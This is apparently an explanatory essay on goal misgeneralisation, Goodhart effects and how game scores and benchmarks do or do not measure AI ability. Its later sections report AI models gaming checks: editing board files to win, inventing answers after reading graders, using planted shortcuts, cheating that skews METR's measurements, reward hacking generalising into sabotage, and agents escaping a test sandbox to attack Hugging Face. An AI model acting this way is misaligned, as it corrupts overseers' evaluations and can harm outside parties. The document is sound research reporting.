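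The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin always was, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

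In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variety reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also collect coins elsewhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a larger region around that corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

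Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and an agent that ignores it still hits it in 55% of those. The agent then misses the coin in only 0.9% of all levels (0.02 × 0.45), so training that stops within 1% of the best possible return could stop with this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in return that training tolerates. The theorem shows only that this can happen. When the coin was moved in 2% of levels, Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly learned the right goal.

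Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible expected return on the level − the agent's expected return

An agent that always runs right has little regret when the coin is at the end and a lot when it is elsewhere. A program that looks for high-regret levels will therefore keep moving the coin until the agent learns to follow it. Training that comes within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret provably avoids goal misgeneralisation on every level the designers can generate. In grid-world experiments, real regret-based training methods did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The proof also holds only if the reward is correct on the unusual levels. The nine-round experiment in Go used a similar idea, and the resources it needed suggest that finding the worst cases may be the hard part.

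### Which goal does the agent learn?

When several goals fit the training data, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

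*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The study trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object first and then another, and tested which object each agent went to when it had a choice of two. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on a second object were also still attracted to features of the first. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so their disagreement about colour and shape mainly shows how hard it is to guess what an agent will learn without testing it.

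The same ambiguity can arise outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may instead learn to predict what the human engineer would say, because both policies do equally well in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) creates a similar problem by training language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. The reward is right every time, but the models learn to choose answers by their position.

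### A gap in ability or a different aim?

Shah and colleagues show the difference between the two kinds of failure using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot even though it kept receiving negative rewards. This is a failure of goal, because the agent was following its partner instead of seeking the reward.

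KataGo's failure is one of ability. Losing the ring of stones doesn't serve any other goal that its play might suggest, and its value output predicts a win almost until the capture. In CoinRun, the agent can still avoid obstacles in the new levels, but it uses that skill to pursue the goal of moving to the right.

CoinRun may not meet every definition of goal misgeneralisation, though. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would be enough. An agent that has never learned to recognise coins might need more than that. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent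 earns little reward while acting as if it had another goal. Neither definition requires the agent to want anything or to have a goal stored inside it.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong aim may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence only causes accidents. Go is a partial counterexample, because an opponent who knows about a gap in the agent's ability can deliberately cause the same failure in game after game.

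### Are these Goodhart effects?

Goodhart's law usually means that optimising a proxy weakens its connection to the goal. Neither the Go case nor the CoinRun case fits this well. In Go, the designers want the agent to win, and the score still measures winning however long the agent trains. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin itself, and going right stopped leading to the coin because the researchers moved it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats goal misgeneralisation as a separate problem from giving a system an imperfect proxy.

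On a broader reading, Goodhart's law arguably applies here too, with performance in training as a proxy for performance in general. Designers want an agent to do well wherever they use it, but training measures only how well it does in the training situations. The proxy can fail outside the range where people first relied on it, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal Goodhart. The Go example also resembles their adversarial kind, because a second party deliberately looks for situations where the proxy fails.

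KataGo's search relies on its value output, which could itself be called a proxy because it only estimates the chance of winning. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 72% when it used 10 million. If the search were overoptimising the estimate, more search should have made KataGo easier to beat. The value output is badly wrong about rings, but more search partly corrects the error.

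It is reasonable to call these failures Goodhart effects if the label reminds designers that a training score covers only some situations. But the label is unhelpful if it leads them to rewrite the reward, which was already right in both cases, instead of changing the range of situations in training. In one respect, these failures are also easier to detect than the boat's, whose score stayed high in the lagoon. The CoinRun agent's reward falls once someone moves the coin, and KataGo's win rate falls once it meets an opponent that can exploit its weakness.

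## What does a high game score show about general ability?

No one could have predicted from KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents that it would lose to the cyclic adversary. People often draw much broader conclusions from a game score, for example that a system that wins at chess can plan well in general. Whether these conclusions are right depends on how the system earned its score and whether systems that do well in games also do well at other tasks.

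### Language models playing each other

In August 2025, Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which large language models play games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues for it by pointing to flaws in ordinary benchmarks. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, and a benchmark stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. Tests judged by people avoid these problems but depend on the judges' tastes. A game has an undisputed winner and gets harder as the opponents get better. Google publishes the code for the games and for the harnesses, which connect each model to a game, so anyone can inspect the conditions.

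The drawback of rating models against each other is that their ratings would not change if they all improved by the same amount. Google acknowledged at the launch that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model, so first place on the chess leaderboard meant first among general-purpose models.

A reliable ranking also takes many games. OpenAI's o3 won the eight-model knockout tournament held at the launch, but the leaderboard uses matches between every pair of models. Google planned more than a hundred per pair, while the organisers later said 40 or more, as quoted by Chessdom. Both numbers are far below the roughly 780 games needed to detect a 55% win rate reliably.

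Chess players can see the whole board, but people make most real decisions with incomplete information. For this reason, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced in February the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which a team of villagers has to identify hidden enemies through conversation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf leaderboards at the time. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls the platform independent, but Google helps to run it and made both leading models. The published code does give outsiders a way to check the results.

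Game Arena later grew to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines their results into a single rating for each model on the Elo scale. Some games finish much faster than others and produce more results, so the researchers weight the results to give every game the same total influence. A single rating can't represent rock-paper-scissors relationships like the one between KataGo, its adversaries and amateurs.

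The weighting of games can change who comes first. Suppose A and B play 900 games of chess and 100 hands of poker, and A wins 40% of the chess games and 80% of the poker hands. If every result counts equally, A has won 44% and rates 42 points below B. If chess and poker count equally, A's share is 60% and it rates 70 points above B. Equal weights are a sensible default, but they make the choice of games more important. Five of the ten games are two-player board games in which both sides can see everything, so such games make up half of the overall rating.

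To find out what the games measure, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers who had not worked on the paper to rate how much each game requires each of six skills, such as planning, reasoning about uncertainty and understanding other players. Between 3 and 15 people rated each game, and their agreement was 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement. These ratings show what experts think a game requires, but a model may win in some other way. For example, the first player in Four in a Row can always force a win, so a model that has memorized the winning moves from its training data needs little planning.

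Google's launch post suggests that planning and adapting in a game resemble the thinking needed for hard problems in science and business. Neither that post nor Kelly's update tests this. A useful test would compare models released at about the same time and check whether their game ratings predict performance on new tasks better than existing benchmarks do. Across models released at different times, game ratings and performance at office work could rise together just because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

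### How good is "superhuman" at Atari?

Atari games provide a fixed measure, since 10,000 points in a game means the same thing every year. But the early Atari benchmark was deterministic, so the same joystick actions from the same starting point always produced the same game. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a long sequence of actions, without reacting to anything on the screen.

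Machado, Bellemare and colleagues recommended "sticky actions" as a remedy in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018). On each frame, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. If a memorised sequence changes direction 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first delay, the character is in a slightly different place, and the rest of the sequence may no longer work. An agent that watches the screen can easily correct for these delays, because they average only a third of a frame, or less than a hundredth of a second.

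Claims of superhuman play also depend on which human the researchers choose. To compare games with different point systems, they usually calculate

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

A result of 100% means the agent did as well as the human. In much of the early work, the human was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde used human world records instead, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman performance might not be accurate.

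An invented example shows how much this choice matters and how an average can mislead. It assumes that random play scores zero in all five games.

| Game | Agent | Tester | World record | Agent relative to tester | Agent relative to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 4,000% | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 600 | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
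| 5 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | | | | 840% | 15% |
| Median | | | | 60% | 10% |

The agent's mean score is more than eight times the tester's, although the agent loses to the tester in four of the five games. The first game accounts for almost all of the mean. The median summarizes the results better here, but it doesn't show whether an agent has failed a game completely. It would still be 60% if the agent improved from 0% to 55% in the last game.

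Agent57 avoided the averaging problem by beating a human benchmark in each of 57 games, but the significance of that result still depends on the benchmark. It also learned each game separately, so its results are good evidence that one learning method works for many games, but much weaker evidence of what a trained agent could do in a game it has never played.

### An unfamiliar game without instructions

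The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark aimed at this gap. It puts an agent into a small, unfamiliar turn-based puzzle game without instructions, so the agent has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. More broadly, the foundation aims to measure how far current systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

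When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while people could solve all the games. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the score depends on how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. If ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions, the baseline is 40 actions, and the six who failed don't affect it. So although people collectively solved every game, a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

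OpenAI wrote that post in July because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8%. It blamed the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

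ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its harness simple. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's designers had evidently supplied much of the ability. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, later ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that all users of a company's programming interface (API) can turn on, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

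### One model, two scores on the same day

Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on private games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

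| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter's best result also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the best Standard result. The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter, although ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The most likely reason for the gap between the harnesses is that a model on the Standard one has to decide what it will need later and write it down, so its score partly reflects how well it takes notes.

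OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote discloses that Astra used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings that do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people may look back on this model as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

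ARC Prize called the results a step change in ability. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the foundation had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency for longer. But it declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and the foundation believes a future AGI should also be able to solve them with the Standard harness.

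ARC Prize's conclusion is better supported. The Standard scores are the right ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and admits that TNW's earlier coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. The adapter's score is useful for estimating what Astra can do when customers use it with the features OpenAI recommends.

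Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that any developer can use its features. Both can be true, since anyone can turn the features on for OpenAI's models, but a rival would need equivalent features for its own models. Other models also improve a lot with more help. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

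Scores on the public games need particular caution because developers can study those games in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score on them in July for a system called Tycho, in a section whose results ARC Prize leaves readers to validate. According to ARC Prize, one successful entrant in a competition based on the benchmark found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official ranking.

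### Do the scores carry over to other work?

OpenAI's launch figures allow a rough check of whether ARC-AGI-3 scores track ability in other areas. This table replaces Astra's 99.9% with its Standard score so that the scores in the first row are comparable. The other rows cover scientific tasks, research-level mathematics, software engineering and an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

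| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% | 7.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 30.0% | 22.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| DeepSWE | 74.1% | 73.7% | 72.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 |

The scientific tasks rank the three models in the same order as the puzzle games, with Astra far ahead. The order is also the same in software engineering, but the models scored almost the same. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but about ten points lower in mathematics. On the broad index, Astra scored barely higher than Sol and lower than Opus 5. Artificial Analysis has since made that index harder, and Astra tied for first place on a version from 7 September, so the older version may have understated Astra's lead over Sol.

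Three models are far too few to establish how closely these tests are related, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. But the figures still show that an eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 need not bring a similar gain in other work.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

Even with one model and one harness, a score can depend on how the testers treat attempts that break the rules. In a recent example from software rather than games, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

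Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR got three very different results depending on how it handled those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
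| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the testers leave out the four cheating attempts, its success rate is three out of six, or 50%, so its horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

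METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

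METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. That conclusion is less independent than one based on METR's own measurement. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, but says their review did not change its conclusions.

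In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how high an agent can score by cheating when nobody checks for it. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the researchers built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents. It scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It scored about 98% and 73% on the other two.

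The researchers attribute this mainly to poor isolation, meaning that the benchmarks did not sufficiently separate the agent being tested from the system grading it. Because they set out to find such weaknesses, their results do not show how often ordinary models exploit them, or that any company's published score is false. The results do mean that a perfect score on one of those benchmarks was not, by itself, evidence that an agent could do any of the tasks.

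## Do language models game automatic checks in the same way?

The boat in CoastRunners learned to circle the lagoon because circling earned points in the game it was training on. Language models learn exploits during training in much the same way, but they can also cheat at tasks they have never trained on. A model can read the files it can access, work out how a program will grade its answer, and look for an easier way to pass. Researchers therefore study both which exploits training rewards and whether a trained model exploits other checks.

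### A program that passes its tests and is wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns mathematics and programming into something like a game, in which the model answers each problem and a verifier scores the answer.

The verifier checks only part of what the designers want. A faulty mathematical argument that ends in the right number receives the full reward, and so does a faulty program that gives the right output on every test input.

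Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an example that shows how little a test may reveal. A function has to find the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9:

correct version: a + (n − 1) × d

faulty version: a + (n − 2) × d

For the fifth term of the sequence above, the correct version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so a test on these inputs exposes the mistake. But if d is 0, every term equals a, and both versions return a. A verifier whose tests all had d = 0 would accept the faulty program.

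Few people would write such poor tests, but larger programs can have faults that appear only on rare inputs. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, twenty randomly chosen tests will miss the fault about 98% of the time.

A model that can see the tests could also write a program that returns 9 when the inputs are 1, 5 and 2, without any method for finding other terms. If an honest mistake or a lookup like this passes the tests, it gets the same reward as a correct program, so training reinforces it just as much.

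Bottman and Oblomkov used the fact that tests can show a program to be wrong but never prove it right to study when training teaches a model to bluff. They asked models whether a function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which software can check, or it could answer "correct", which the reward accepted without checking. Suppose "correct" pays b, a working counterexample pays r, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, the expected rewards are

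bluff ("correct") = b

honest attempt ("buggy", with a counterexample) = p × r

The honest attempt earns more reward on average when pr/b is above 1. Before this training, one of their models found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so p was 0.735. With r at 1, setting b, the reward for answering "correct", to 0.6 gives a ratio of about 1.2, so the honest attempt earns more. Raising b to 0.9 lowers the ratio to about 0.8, and the bluff then earns more.

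The experiments covered code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the models got better at earning the checked reward before bluffing took over. Rewarding honest attempts much more caused the opposite fault, and at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The researchers deliberately rewarded an unchecked answer, so their results show how the incentive works but not how often companies' rewards contain it.

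This kind of failure can go unnoticed for a long time while the reward rises. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### From a chess game to eight kinds of task

Palisade Research gave an early demonstration of such gaming outside training in a 2025 study. It asked reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, to beat a strong chess engine. Some of them altered the files that stored the position instead of trying to win by legal moves.

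*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) ran a similar test with noughts and crosses. The model played X from a lost position, in which O threatened to complete either of two diagonals and X could block only one. The prompt also described files the model could edit, including one containing the board. OpenAI's o3-mini chose to edit a file in 37.1% of its responses, compared with 17.5% for the older o1.

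Those averages depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. None of the three models chose to edit a file when it had no further instructions. When the instructions said that the player always finds a creative way to win, the models chose to edit a file 77.3% of the time. The files existed only as text in the prompt, and each model gave a single response, so the study measured only the models' stated choices.

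*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) introduces a broader suite of eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. Three involve coding tools. In the data-entry setting, the model must answer questions stored in files, but one file is empty. A program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. The model games the task if it invents an answer without reporting that the question is missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in one run, after reading the grading program and finding that it checked only the format. In the other two coding settings, one easy and one hard, a test expects the wrong output, and the model games the task by writing a program that passes the test.

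The remaining five settings do not involve code. A sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. A customer service agent has to share a link for rating its work, but might leave it out when the customer is angry. To exclude omissions unrelated to the customer's mood, the researchers subtract the omission rate for friendly customers from the rate for angry ones. If the agent omitted the link for 50% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 40%. The last two settings are multiple-choice, and a wrong answer or harmful action earns the higher reward.

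Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

### Does reasoning training cause the gaming?

To find out, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. The later model in each pair was the earlier one with added reasoning training, which included RLVR on mathematics and code. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the other three came from the developers of Mistral, Qwen and OLMo.

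The later model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. At those increases, a gaming rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, probably because its earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%, for DeepSeek.

On average across the models, gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. A larger effect in coding would be expected if models learned exploits from coding exercises and reused them. The rise in the other settings is more interesting, because these models had probably not practised withholding a customer's rating link for a reward.

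Part of the increase may come from greater ability, though. The researchers noticed that the earlier models struggled to make progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that never reaches the empty file can't invent an answer for it. Suppose the earlier model reaches an opportunity to cheat in 40% of its attempts and cheats in a quarter of those, for a gaming rate of 10%. If the later model reaches one in 80% of its attempts and also cheats in a quarter of those, its rate is 20%, even though it is no more willing to cheat. Measuring how often each model reached the opportunity would separate greater ability from greater willingness to cheat.

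The pairs also differ in more than RLVR. The later OLMo model was trained on preferences too, and some of the others learned from reward models on a wider range of tasks. A cleaner experiment would be to save copies of one model throughout a single RLVR run and test each copy. This would also show whether gaming rises gradually or suddenly. The researchers leave this for future work.

In the two settings with a wrong test, a model might reasonably think the user asked it to pass all the tests. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by letting the model withdraw without submitting any code. The multiple-choice settings are unrealistic, but they are cheap to run and even weak models can cheat in them. The researchers chose exploits that require little skill so they could compare models of different ability, and they acknowledge that the suite may miss complicated exploits by stronger models.

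They also varied how much each model reasoned before acting. All six models in this comparison gamed the checks more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with reasoning switched off. So longer reasoning during the task is probably not the main cause of the increase, and what the model learned in training may matter more.

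### Shortcuts planted in text games

Detecting cheating usually requires a person or another language model to review what an agent did, which is slow or unreliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by hiding shortcuts in games and writing software to detect when a model uses one. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, covers 21 text games and gives each player a simulated file system alongside the game.

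In single-player games, a file may contain the solution, or the game's source code may have a bug the player can exploit. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions, and another lets the player insert text into what the opponent reads each turn. The table shows how often 12 models used each shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Average of 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
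| Read the hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% (several models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Exploit the bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (several models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Insert text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (several models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The average across the four shortcuts was 17.2%, and model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less than any other model but interfered with its opponent far more, so testing only one of these shortcuts would give a misleading impression of the model.

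Each percentage is a hack rate, meaning the share of three-game runs in which the model uses a shortcut in at least one game. A model with an independent 6% chance of cheating in each game would therefore have a hack rate of about 17%.

Models cheated more when the games were harder. Roth and colleagues tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding discs, and the sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

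One explanation is that cheating helps more when honest play is likely to fail. If a model solves 90% of easy puzzles, a file that guarantees a solution raises its success rate by 10 points. If it solves only 20% of hard ones, the same file raises its success rate by 80 points. But a stuck model may also spend longer looking around, which would make it more likely to find the file. The hack rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

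The researchers also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which goes beyond what this experiment shows. A model that remembers where the solution is can find it more easily next time, so it may cheat again without having become more inclined to cheat. Researchers could test this by telling a model where the solution is, without any record of having used it, and checking whether it cheats as often as a model that remembers cheating.

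This result also comes from one game and 20 runs per model. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this set-up.

### Does cheating spread beyond graded tasks?

A model that cheats only when it expects to be graded mainly damages test scores and whatever it can access during the test. If cheating changes its behaviour more broadly, people who use it for ordinary work are also at risk.

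Some evidence suggests that cheating spreads from one graded task to another. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of reward hacking that did little harm. The rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. But all the tasks were artificial, and their similar structure makes it easier for a model to carry a strategy from one to another.

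Two studies by Anthropic reached different conclusions about whether models that learn to game automatic checks also misbehave in other ways. The first, published in November 2025, started with a model trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. The researchers gave it information about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to hack them and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the study as showing that reinforcing certain hacks can lead to worse behaviour.

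In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many benchmarks. But it did no worse than the regular Opus model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

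Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The November model had not been trained as an assistant before it learned to hack, whereas the August model was a version of Claude. The August researchers also selected bad environments much more deliberately. Most importantly, they varied whether the same kind of request looked like a graded task, so they could see what triggered the misconduct.

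The results may also differ less than they seem to. After Anthropic gave the November model standard safety training in a chat format, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Agent tasks look more like the coding exercises in which it had learned to cheat. Both models may have tied their misconduct to certain kinds of task, with the November study dividing the tasks differently. Running the same requests on both models, with and without signs of grading, would test this.

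Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, based on 2025 research by Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it became harmful in general, even giving dangerous advice to a bored user. This did not happen when the request for insecure code came with a harmless reason, such as a cybersecurity class. Hacker Opus might similarly have learned to cheat as part of getting through its training, without a wider change in how it behaves. This explanation fits the reported results, but the blog offers it as a guess.

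Public accounts of the August findings also contradict each other. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that Anthropic's August research showed cheating carrying over into more serious misalignment. That description fits the November study much better. Astral Codex Ten's account is more credible on this point because it describes the individual tests and the exception for visible graders.

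Even if models misbehave only during graded tasks, they can still harm people outside those tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Two trackers with very different rates

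By late 2026, two public projects were tracking how often leading models cheat. The first, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), was released in September by a team mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Each task in its behavioural categories combines a difficult assignment, a reason to expect honest work and an opportunity to cheat. In one task, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Information stored with the image points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent may notice this clue, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

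CheatBench's categories range from mathematical research to board games and office work. The researchers became interested in cheating while testing agents on freelance jobs. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika gave the example of an agent that might fake a three-dimensional rendering by generating an ordinary image.

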